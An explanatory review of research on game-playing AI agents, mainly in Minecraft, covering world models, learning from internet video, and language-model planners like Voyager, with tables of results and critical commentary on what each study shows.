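| Item | Copying people, network trained from scratch | Copying people, starting from Gemma 3 | Copying people, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4, with imagined practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
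| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of imagined practice. It makes no real difference to the early items, where copying already works nearly every time, but it raises the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also makes the agent faster. In successful games, the agent reached the iron pickaxe after 13.3 minutes on average, compared with 17.0 for the policy that only copied. The diamond rate is based on seven successes in 1,000 games, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 1.4%. DreamerV3's 0.4% came from an easier version of the game with half the time, so the two diamond rates are not directly comparable.

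Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google, was trained on far more data than the world model. Using it raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 11.2%, so general knowledge of images and text did transfer to play, but the world model helped more. Hafner and colleagues take this as a sign that a network learns things useful for acting when it predicts video. That is plausible, but the world model was trained on the full set of Minecraft recordings, while the Gemma agent was trained only on the clips with completed tasks. The comparison therefore cannot separate the value of video prediction from the value of seeing more Minecraft.

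The agents in the table also got substantial help with planning. During each test, the researchers gave them a fixed list of 25 instructions in order, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out the steps, but people chose them and their order. When trained and tested without task instructions, the same world-model policy made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of games instead of 89.4%, and an iron pickaxe in 0.1% instead of 16.9%.

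### Actions learned in one dimension and tested in another

Most online video has no record of the keys pressed, so Hafner and colleagues tested how many recorded actions the world model needs. One experiment tested transfer between Minecraft's three dimensions, the Overworld, the Nether and the End, which look very different and contain different blocks. The researchers trained a model on video from all three but included the players' actions only for the Overworld, where players start. They then gave it actions from the Nether and the End and measured how well it predicted the next 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds.

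They used two standard measures of how closely a predicted image matches the real one. PSNR is based on the average squared error across pixels, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness, contrast and structure, which is closer to what people notice. The model scored 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM, on a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is a model trained with all of them. So most of the benefit of knowing the actions carried over to places where the model had never seen an action recorded.

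These numbers measure how well the model predicts images, not how well an agent plays. No agent acted in the Nether, and 76% does not mean that three-quarters of the predictions were right. Both measures summarise the whole image, so they are sensitive to whether the view turns correctly when the mouse moves, which works the same way in every dimension. An error in one small inventory slot might barely change them, even though it could decide whether a player can craft a pickaxe. The model had also been trained on video of the Nether, so the dimension was not new to it. In an earlier trial without that video, its predictions there were poor.

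Another test came closer to measuring whether the model had learned the game's rules. A person attempted 16 short tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, with the model generating every frame. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in the best earlier one, Oasis, which tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a context of only 9.6 seconds, and items in its inventory sometimes change for no reason. These flaws make it harder to train a policy for a long task inside the model, and play in the real game remains the proper test.

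### Many tasks instead of one

DreamerV3 trained on one task, and Dreamer 4 on 20 steps towards one goal. DeepMind had earlier trained agents on a huge variety of tasks to see whether they could do ones they had never practised. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space in which software generates both the worlds and the multiplayer games played in them. Agents trained there by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, and each new generation started by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The researchers judged agents by percentiles of their scores across an evaluation set of tasks, because they valued competence at many tasks over excellence at a few.

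The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, which were impossible for people too. The abilities in their trained weights transferred to new tasks in a familiar kind of world, which suggests that practice on enough different tasks can produce skills that work on others. But the held-out tasks came from the same space as the training tasks, so we can't infer from this result how the agents would do in a game that someone else had designed.

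### Easier games that trained agents cannot play

If variety in training helps, agents that train on a single fixed game should be fragile. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that they are in a study of Atari games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Earlier studies had usually made the game harder or simply different, so a lower score might mean only that the new version was difficult. This study mostly made the games easier or changed details that should not matter, using the researchers' tool HackAtari, which overwrites values in a game's memory while it runs.

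Agents that had each trained on one of 17 games for 200 million frames were tested, with no further training, on 32 modified versions of those games. The table shows some of the scores for three of the algorithms on the original and modified games. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
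| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: agent's character turned red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In normal Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had shown that agents learn to rely on the paddle and miss the ball when the paddle stops moving, which explains the Pong result. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a baby kangaroo but also gets points for punching monkeys. With the monkeys removed, PPO scored nothing, presumably because it had learned to fight and not to climb. Collapse is common but not universal, as the Star Gunner row shows.

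For comparison, the researchers recruited more than 120 people online. Each person practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes as a test and another 15 in a modified version. People scored higher in the modified version than in the test in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player constantly, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. IMPALA, which kept more of its ability than the other agents that learn from pixels, lost over half its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games.

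The study probably exaggerates a real difference between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues chose those 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so "10 of 15" is not an estimate of how often agents fail on easier games. People also always played the modified version last and could keep learning throughout the 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were fixed, so the human scores combine transfer with quick learning. And a beginner has more room to improve than an agent that already scores 19 out of 21 at Pong. None of these problems explains why turning a boxer red should wipe out an agent's entire advantage.

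The researchers also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. These agents handled changes of colour well, but most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance, because an agent that recognises the ball and the paddles can still track the wrong one.

### One algorithm or one agent

In all these experiments, the researchers control the world, so they can attribute a success or failure to a particular cause. They also supply part of the solution. DreamerV3 gets rewards for 12 steps on the way to a diamond, and Dreamer 4 gets instructions that list the steps. New human players don't get such a list with the game, although most can ask friends or search the internet.

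More importantly for transfer, DreamerV3 trained a separate policy for each task. The results support the claim that the same learning algorithm can train a good policy for each of many environments. A generalist agent needs a single policy that does well in many environments, including some it wasn't trained in.

PPO shows that an algorithm can learn several games with one set of training settings without producing policies that transfer. It produced strong policies for Pong, Freeway and Kangaroo, but each failed in an easier version of its own game. Blüml and colleagues did not test DreamerV3, which is better than PPO by most measures, so their study does not show whether learning a world model makes an agent less dependent on shortcuts. A world model might reduce this dependence somewhat, because predicting the whole screen in Pong requires representing the ball as well as the opponent's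 paddle, but the policy could still learn to use only the paddle.

A general algorithm saves its users from tuning settings, but in each new world they still have to define a reward, collect experience and wait for training to finish. For Minecraft, that took nine days of computing and 1,400 hours of trial and error in the game. An agent whose skill carried over could start at once. Hafner, the lead researcher, called DreamerV3 a significant step towards general AI. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard computer scientist who praised the results, described them more narrowly to Scientific American, as a single algorithm performing well across diverse tasks. The preprint lists a single world model shared across domains as a direction for future research.

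## Learning to act from internet video

People have recorded far more play than any agent is likely to gather for itself. Baker and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a million hours of Minecraft video from the web. Behaviour cloning needs a record of both the screen and the keys the player pressed, but an ordinary recording shows only the screen. OpenAI's Video PreTraining project inferred the missing actions from the picture. Other researchers have used video to reward an agent, or have looked for videos that show the player's controller on the screen.

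### Inferring the missing key presses

Video PreTraining began with recordings of contractors' gameplay and key presses, which were later used to train Dreamer 4 as well. OpenAI paid the contractors $20 an hour and at first told them only to play Survival mode as they normally would. Baker's group used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action the player took at each moment of a video.

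This is easier than choosing an action, because the model can look at what happened next. Suppose a player opens the inventory. The menu appears a moment later, so a model that sees the later frames can be fairly sure which key the player pressed. A policy has to choose before the menu appears. It must guess what the player wants to do, and players in the same situation often want different things. In symbols, the two networks compute

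$$p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\dots,o_T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

where *T* is the end of the clip. The inverse dynamics model worked on 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds. At the edges of a clip it could see in only one direction, so the researchers used overlapping clips and kept only the predictions for the middle 64 frames of each.

The model correctly predicted 90.6% of key presses and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement on recordings kept out of its training. A policy needed about 100 times as much data to predict actions equally well. In a separate experiment, training the model on more than about 100 hours of recordings did not further improve the policies trained on its labels. Those 100 hours cost around $2,000, so a small amount of paid play was enough to label a far larger amount of free video.

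### What the policy learned from 70,000 hours

Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" found about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it came from other game modes or had logos and players' faces on the screen. The researchers paid people to sort 8,800 sample images, trained a classifier on the results, and used it to cut the collection to about 70,000 hours. Recording that much play would have cost $1.4 million at the contractors' rate.

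The inverse dynamics model labelled the video with actions, and the researchers trained a policy to copy them. The policy had half a billion weights, and training it took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

The policy also learned to idle from the players. People press nothing and leave the mouse still about 35% of the time, but early versions of the policy often did so more than 95% of the time. Idling may reinforce itself because an unchanging screen resembles the moments when players were idle. Removing idle frames from the training data helped.

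Baker and colleagues tested the finished policy in 2,500 games of 60 minutes each. It chopped down trees, made planks, swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per game, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Part of the gap may be because the policy had no instruction to make crafting tables and simply did what players in a similar position tended to do.

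Further behaviour cloning on about 3,000 hours of web video of players starting a new world increased the number of crafting tables the model made 2.5-fold but produced no new skills. Training instead on 420 hours of contractors building houses, which led the model to make stone tools, increased the number 213-fold. That increase is so large partly because the model rarely made crafting tables beforehand.

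When the researchers varied the amount of pretraining video, only the model trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. That model was also about seven times as large as the others in the comparison, so the extra video may not fully explain the result.

### From copying to a diamond pickaxe

In the last stage, Baker's group used reinforcement learning to train the policy to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They rewarded it for every item along the way, from 1/8 for each of the first eight logs to 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond one. Training took about 1.4 million games, or 27 years of play. DreamerV3 trained on 58 days of play, though with an easier interface.

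The researchers had to stop this training from erasing what the policy had learned from video. The policy had copied players smelting iron, for instance, but an agent that is still learning to collect wood earns nothing from that skill and can lose it before it becomes useful. They therefore added a penalty like the one in Dreamer 4, which ties the new policy to the pretrained one:

$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pretrained}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

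KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The weight ρ shrinks during training, so the penalty protects old skills early on and later leaves the policy free to pursue the reward. Results depended heavily on the starting point and on this penalty:

| Training before reinforcement learning | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| None | A few sticks from breaking leaves; never collected logs reliably |
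| Web video | Iron ore and a furnace, but no iron ingot |
| Web video, then videos of new worlds | Diamond pickaxe |
| Web video, then videos of new worlds, but no penalty | Crafting table |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For contractors given the same goal, the figures were 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent was therefore at least as good as the contractors at finding diamonds, but much worse at making a diamond pickaxe. The researchers trained each version only once, so luck in training could partly explain the results.

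This is good evidence that skills learned from video can make later practice productive, since an untrained network made almost no progress with the same reward. The agent played on new maps, but in the same game as in the web videos, which probably included players making diamond pickaxes.

### MineCLIP: video as a source of rewards

Video can also help an agent even when the player's actions are neither recorded nor inferred. For MineDojo, Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of transcripts. They also collected 6,735 Minecraft wiki pages and over 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. They used only the videos and transcripts to develop their agents. They suggested that the wiki's recipes could help with planning and that the Reddit posts could be used to fine-tune language models, but they tested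 neither idea.

The videos went into MineCLIP, the model that also served as a judge of creative tasks. It has one network that turns a video clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that does the same for text. Its score *s* is high when the two embeddings are similar. Fan's group trained it on 640,000 pairs, each containing a 16-second clip *v* and the words *c* spoken during it. For a batch of *B* pairs, this type of training minimises

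$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp s(v_b,c_b)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp s(v_b,c_k)}$$

The loss is small when the model scores each clip as a better match for its own narration than for narration from other clips. If one narrator is talking about cows and another about lava, the model has to learn what cows and lava look like in Minecraft to match them correctly.

To use MineCLIP as a reward, the researchers give an agent a written goal such as milking a cow. At each step, MineCLIP scores how well the last 16 frames the agent saw match the goal, and this score becomes the reward. The score can rise as soon as a cow comes into view, so the agent gets some guidance before it succeeds.

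On eight tasks with automatic checks, the agents also received a reward for success itself. Fan's group compared them with agents that received only the success reward, and with agents whose detailed reward the researchers had written by hand using the game's hidden state. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Success reward only | MineCLIP and success | Handwritten reward |
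|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Milk a cow | 0.0 | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.3 | 83.5 | 48.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.0 | 12.1 | 52.3 |
| Hunt a sheep | 0.3 | 8.1 | 41.9 |
| Fight a spider | 47.8 | 80.5 | 87.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 8.8 | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| Fight a pigman | 0.0 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

MineCLIP clearly beats the success reward alone. Fan and colleagues also call it comparable to the handwritten reward, because a statistical test across the eight tasks found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, since a test on eight tasks with such uneven results could easily miss a real difference. On both sheep tasks, the handwritten reward was more than 30 points better.

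The researchers then gave two new tasks to an agent that had trained on 12 others. It hunted a pig in 1.3% of attempts and obtained spider string in 1.6%. After a little more training with the MineCLIP reward, those rates rose to 46.0% and 36.5%. An agent that started from scratch, with the same reward and amount of practice, reached 0% and 12.5%. Both agents used MineCLIP, so the difference came from the first agent's earlier practice in the game, not from the videos.

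### STEVE-1: adding instructions

The Video PreTraining policy cannot take instructions. Baker's group tried adding transcripts of what players said in their videos, but this made the policy only weakly steerable. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) made the policy much more steerable by combining it with MineCLIP.

The researchers had plenty of recorded play but few recordings with written instructions, so they took goals from the recordings themselves, a method called hindsight relabelling. A program picks a random moment in a recording and treats what the player is doing then as the goal of the steps before it. If the player is chopping a tree 40 seconds in, the preceding seconds become a demonstration of how to get to a tree and chop it. The goal *z* is MineCLIP's embedding of the 16 frames up to that moment. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy to copy the player's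 actions given the history and the goal.

These goals are video embeddings, but users write instructions in words. A second, small network therefore translates the embedding of an instruction into the kind of video embedding the policy takes as input. Its training data started with 2,000 clips that people had matched to instructions, less than 30 minutes of play in total. The computing for STEVE-1 cost only $60 because others had already done the expensive training.

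Even with a goal, the policy often ignored it and did what players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. They run the policy with the goal and without it, then exaggerate the difference:

$$\text{logits} = (1+\lambda)\,f(o,z) - \lambda f(o)$$

Logits are the scores a network gives to possible actions before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the goal is to get dirt. Walking scores 2 with or without the goal, while digging scores 2 with the goal and 1 without it. Without guidance, the policy would be equally likely to walk or dig. Guidance with λ = 5 adds five times the difference the goal makes to each score, so walking stays at 2 and digging rises to 7, which makes digging about 150 times as likely as walking. Values of λ between 5 and 7 worked best, and guidance increased the wood collected 15-fold.

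STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. When given text prompts, it collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as a Video PreTraining policy with no goal. Its performance was sensitive to wording: it collected an average of 9.2 blocks when prompted with "get dirt" and 26.7 when the prompt made the request in five different ways.

STEVE-1 had more trouble with tasks that took more than one step. When the researchers gave it only a clip of the final goal, such as making planks or building a tower, it almost always failed. When they first gave it a clip of someone gathering the materials, it made planks in 70% of attempts and built a tower in 50%, so it could carry out the steps once people had put them in order.

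Park, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *CrafterDojo*, have since rebuilt Video PreTraining, MineCLIP and STEVE-1 for Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game with its own technology tree. Almost no video of people playing Crafter exists, so they trained agents by reinforcement learning and recorded 20,000 runs. Because they already knew every action in these runs, they did not need an inverse dynamics model. The method can therefore work without internet video, but then someone has to produce skilled play first, which is the hard part in a game like Minecraft.

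### NitroGen: reading the controller off the screen

An inverse dynamics model for Minecraft learns only what Minecraft's keys do, so extending the approach to a thousand games would mean recording people playing many of them. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found an easier source of actions in videos where players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the buttons lighting up as they press them. This was once done mainly by speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, but it has since spread. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video from 818 people.

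To extract the actions, the researchers first used a program that finds the gamepad on screen by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common controllers. A network then takes that part of the screen from pairs of consecutive frames and predicts which buttons are down and where each joystick is on an 11 × 11 grid. The researchers trained this network on eight million artificial images, made by drawing controllers with known button and joystick positions over game footage.

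The last step removes stretches of video in which the player does little. As with Video PreTraining, a policy trained on all the video did nothing too often. The researchers kept only segments with some input in at least half of the time steps. These segments made up 55% of the data, or 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The researchers also covered the gamepad in the training images, since the policy could otherwise have read the player's inputs from it.

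To check the extraction, Magne and colleagues recorded six games along with the real inputs. Accuracy for the buttons averaged 0.96, and the joystick positions had an average R² of 0.84. R² compares the squared errors of the estimates x̂ with those from always guessing the average position x̄:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\hat x_i)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

A score of 0.84 means that the squared error is 16% of that of the simple guess. Other errors remain even when the extraction is perfect. The on-screen gamepad lags slightly behind the player's inputs, and players can reassign buttons, so the same press may have different effects in two videos of the same game.

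The collection is broad but uneven. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each, so together they make up more than a third of the total. Action role-playing games account for 34.9% of the hours and platform games for 18.4%, while games that need a keyboard are rare.

### Sixteen actions from one frame

NitroGen's policy receives a single frame and produces the next 16 actions together, as a chunk. Each action sets every button and both joysticks. Producing actions in chunks gave more consistent movement than choosing them one at a time.

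The policy generates these actions by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an output in small steps. This is useful when several actions would be reasonable. If half the players at a fork steer left and half steer right, a network trained to minimise the squared error of a single predicted joystick position would steer down the middle, which no player did. With flow matching, different starting noise can lead to different choices.

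During training, the researchers mix a player's real chunk of actions *a* with random noise ε, where *s* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the real actions. Given this mixture and the frame *o*, the network π learns to predict the direction from the noise to the actions:

$$a^{(s)} = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,a, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,\epsilon}\left\|\pi_\theta\!\left(a^{(s)},o,s\right)-(a-\epsilon)\right\|^2$$

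Take one joystick value, with a real position of 0.8 and noise of −0.4. The direction to predict is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. At *s* = 0.25 the mixture is −0.1, and moving the remaining three-quarters of the way in that direction adds 0.9, which gives 0.8 again. In play there is no real action to aim for, so the policy starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted direction in 16 small steps:

$$a^{(s+1/16)} = a^{(s)} + \tfrac{1}{16}\,\pi_\theta\!\left(a^{(s)},o,s\right)$$

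### Thirty tasks in ten games

Magne and colleagues also built a test suite of five 2D and five 3D commercial games, with three tasks in each. Eleven tasks involve combat, ten involve navigation, and nine depend on features specific to one game. People judge whether the agent succeeds. The games have no built-in interface for research software, so the team wrote a program that intercepts the computer's clock and freezes the game while the policy computes its next actions. Because of these pauses, the results, as with EviCraft, don't show how well the agent plays in real time.

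Without any fine-tuning, one NitroGen policy completed some tasks in games of very different styles. The training videos could include these games, so this was not generally a test on new games. Some of the games have fixed levels that the policy might partly have memorised, while others generate new levels each time. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups and concluded that NitroGen can adapt to unfamiliar levels. But with only 15 attempts per game, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

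### Holding out one game

The more direct test of transfer used two games. One was a roguelike, a game whose levels change with every attempt, seen from above at an angle. The other was a 3D action role-playing game. For each game, the researchers pretrained NitroGen on all the other games and fine-tuned it on a limited amount of video from the held-out one. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same video with the same amount of computation.

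Pretraining raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in the roguelike and 25% in the role-playing game across different amounts of video. Magne and colleagues suggest that the second gain was larger because the training data contains many more role-playing games. This seems likely, but the comparison can't establish it because it covers only two games, which also differ in viewpoint and rules.

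In the role-playing game, with 30 hours of video, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. These are relative gains:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}} - p_{\text{scratch}}}{p_{\text{scratch}}}$$

The same relative gain can mean very different things in practice. In this table, the success rates for the network trained from scratch are invented:

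| Type of task | Relative gain | If the rate from scratch were 10% | If the rate from scratch were 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Combat | 52% | 15.2% | 60.8% |
| Navigation | 25% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Specific to the game | 5% | 10.5% | 42.0% |

In the first case, pretraining adds about five successes in every 100 combat attempts, and the agent still usually fails. In the second, it adds about 21, and the agent wins more than half the time. The headline figure of 52% is the largest of the three and comes from one game with one amount of data.

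### What video supplies

The held-out game test is evidence that watching people play other games can teach an agent to move around and fight, at least when the new game resembles the old ones and the agent gets some training on it. Action games share many conventions, so a policy that has learned to dodge an attack in one may need only small adjustments in the next.

Videos of other games don't show the features peculiar to one game. A model can learn such features from video that does show them. The Video PreTraining policy, for example, learned to turn logs into planks and planks into a crafting table just by copying players. NitroGen's 5% gain therefore suggests a lack of relevant examples more than a weakness of video itself.

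Whether agents can learn to plan from video is harder to judge. Magne and colleagues describe NitroGen as a fast-reacting model that can neither plan far ahead nor follow instructions. But it sees only one frame at a time and has no memory of earlier ones, so it could not plan far ahead whatever the videos contained. The researchers found that adding frames did not help, but they had chosen tasks in which the first frame was enough to show what to do.

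Results from Minecraft suggest that an agent can learn the individual steps of a long task from video without learning to combine them. The Video PreTraining policy was trained to imitate players using furnaces, but on its own it got no further than making a crafting table. It made diamond pickaxes after researchers rewarded it for each item along the way, and STEVE-1 made planks when researchers first prompted it to gather logs.

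## Language models that plan and write code in Minecraft

STEVE-1 could make planks, but only after people had prompted it to gather logs. A language model can often figure out that order itself. It is a network trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, including Minecraft guides, recipe lists and a lot of program code. It can therefore work backwards from a wooden pickaxe to three planks, two sticks and a crafting table, and from those to logs, then write a program that carries out the steps in order.

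A language model's text output can't move the character by itself, so researchers have to connect the model either to a code library such as Mineflayer or to a trained policy such as STEVE-1. They also have to ask whether the agent learned anything by playing or only drew on information about Minecraft in its training data.

### One full cycle of Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) describes an agent that sets its own tasks and writes its own programs for Mineflayer. It mainly uses OpenAI's GPT-4, along with the cheaper GPT-3.5. Neither model's weights change during play, so the agent has to store what it learns outside them, mainly in a skill library, a growing collection of programs that have worked.

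Each cycle starts with a task. A prompt tells GPT-4 that the aim is to discover as many different things as possible, and lists the character's health, position and inventory, the blocks nearby, and the tasks completed and failed so far. GPT-4 answers with one short task, such as crafting an axe. The prompt rules out building and placing things, because the agent receives no picture of the screen and could not check the result. (SIMA 2 later used a model to set its tasks too.)

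Next, the agent searches the library for useful programs. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for how to do the task, and another model turns this suggestion and the latest feedback from the game into an embedding. The agent compares this embedding with those of the library's program descriptions and adds the five programs whose descriptions match most closely to GPT-4's next prompt.

GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function that can call the retrieved programs and ready-made functions such as `mineBlock`, which mines and collects a named block within 32 blocks of the character. The agent runs the function and collects any error. In one example, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe". Minecraft has acacia planks but no acacia axe, so the program stopped with an error indicating that no such item existed. GPT-4 received this error along with its old code and wrote a new version that made a wooden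 axe from the same planks. GPT-4 also uses messages from the game to revise its code, such as a message that the character needs two more planks to make sticks.

A separate GPT-4 call takes the task and the character's current state and outputs whether the task is complete and, if not, what went wrong. Five pieces of raw iron count as success at mining five iron ore, because the ore drops raw iron. The check sometimes failed to recognize spider string in the inventory as a sign that the character had beaten a spider.

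If the check passes, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program and the agent stores both. Later programs can call the stored one, so a function for making an iron pickaxe doesn't have to repeat the steps for making sticks. After four failed rounds, the agent records the task as failed and asks for another, though it may retry the failed task later.

### What the skill library added

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, with up to 160 rounds of prompting per run. It found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of three general-purpose methods they had adapted to Minecraft. ReAct, one of the three, found two to four kinds of item per run, mostly things like dirt and seeds.

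The table shows how many rounds the agents needed, on average, to make their first tool of each material:

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |

The headline claim that Voyager is "up to 15.3 times faster" comes from the first column, where the number of rounds fell from 92 to six. The library contributed almost nothing to this speedup, since Voyager took seven rounds without it. The library may matter more for iron and diamond, but a single run that reached diamond tools is weak evidence. The game was also easier than standard Survival mode because the character kept its inventory when it died.

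The researchers then removed or replaced other parts of Voyager. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items the agent found by 93%, because it often got tasks that were far too hard. Removing the success check cut the number by 73%. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. Much of Voyager's success therefore depended on abilities GPT-4 already had, such as programming and choosing a sensible next step.

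For a test of transfer, the researchers put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for four items. Each agent had three attempts per item, with a limit of 50 rounds. The table gives the average number of rounds and, in brackets, the number of successes:

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Voyager with its library | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
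| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | – (0) | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) |

Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without the library, so the library mainly saved time, cutting the average from about 30 rounds to 19. AutoGPT's results are more striking because it went from no successes to four in 12 attempts when it was given programs that another agent had written. This is real reuse of experience, although the number of attempts is small.

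Parts of these tasks were familiar, although the researchers call the tasks unseen. In one of the three earlier runs, the agent had already obtained gold ingots, redstone (an ingredient of a compass) and diamonds. The new world also had the same recipes and Mineflayer functions, so the stored programs still worked. In terms of the four kinds of transfer, the test involved a new map and some new tasks within a familiar game.

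GPT-4 sometimes made mistakes about the game, such as setting the task of crafting a copper sword, which did not exist at the time, or trying to burn cobblestone as fuel. Still, the researchers found that the agent could do without a Minecraft wiki because GPT-3.5 already understood the game well. They suggested that a similar reference would be more useful in a field the model hadn't been trained on.

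### Three other designs

DEPS, Ghost in the Minecraft and JARVIS-1, three agents from the same period, also use a language model as the planner. They differ in the input they give the model and in how they carry out its plans.

| Agent | What it adds to the language model | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Tasks it sets itself and a library of programs | Writes code |
| DEPS | Explanations of failures, followed by a new plan | Learned controller |
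| Ghost in the Minecraft | Wiki pages, recipes and a written memory of plans | Scripted actions |
| JARVIS-1 | A memory of successful cases that includes images | Learned controller |

DEPS stands for "Describe, Explain, Plan and Select". After a failure, the agent describes what happened, and the language model explains what went wrong and revises the plan. The agent selects which subgoal to pursue next. This helps when the original plan left out a prerequisite. If the character can't mine iron because it has only a wooden pickaxe, the new plan can add a step to craft a stone one.

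In *Ghost in the Minecraft*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) rely less on what the model learned in training. They give it the game's recipes and text from the Minecraft wiki, including the depths at which diamonds are common. The agent writes each goal as an item, a quantity, the materials and tools required, and relevant notes. Each material or tool then becomes a goal, until the agent reaches items that require nothing else, such as logs. Working back up this tree of goals gives the order of the steps.

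For each step, the language model chooses from a short list of scripted actions, such as exploring to find an object, digging down to a given level or crafting an item. The researchers built this list by having a language model break MineDojo's tasks into actions and then merging the common ones. When a plan works, the agent stores the plan's actions. If it later reaches the same goal in another way, the model combines the plans into a general one.

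The agent obtained all 262 items in the Overworld, compared with 78 for earlier agents. Its success rate at getting a diamond was 47.5 percentage points higher than that of the previous best agent, which succeeded about 20% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report that this took two days on 32 processor cores and no graphics processors, though that excludes the large amount of computation used to train the language model. The result is strong evidence that a planner can cover most of the game when it has correct recipes and reliable actions. Because the researchers supplied all the recipes, there is little evidence that the agent could discover one itself.

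JARVIS-1 stores both text and images from situations in which its plans succeeded. When given a new goal, it retrieves similar cases and gives them to its multimodal model as examples. STEVE-1 carries out the plans, and it may fail at a step it completed in the previous game. A good memory is therefore less reliable for JARVIS-1, though more useful, than it is for Voyager, whose stored programs do much the same thing each time.

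### Echo: learning by analogy

Two studies from 2026 tried to make better use of such memories. *Experience Transfer for Multimodal LLM Agents in Minecraft Game* (Li, Liu and colleagues) presents Echo, an agent that looks for new tasks resembling ones it has completed. Echo describes each success under five headings: how things are arranged, their physical properties, how actions change them, their functions, and how the agent interacts with them.

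Suppose Echo has made a wooden pickaxe. It searches its memory for similar cases and finds that planks and stone are both materials for tools. It adds these cases to its language model's prompt, and the model proposes a new task, making a stone pickaxe, and adapts the old steps to it. Echo then tries the plan and stores it only if it works. Showing a model examples instead of changing its weights is called in-context learning.

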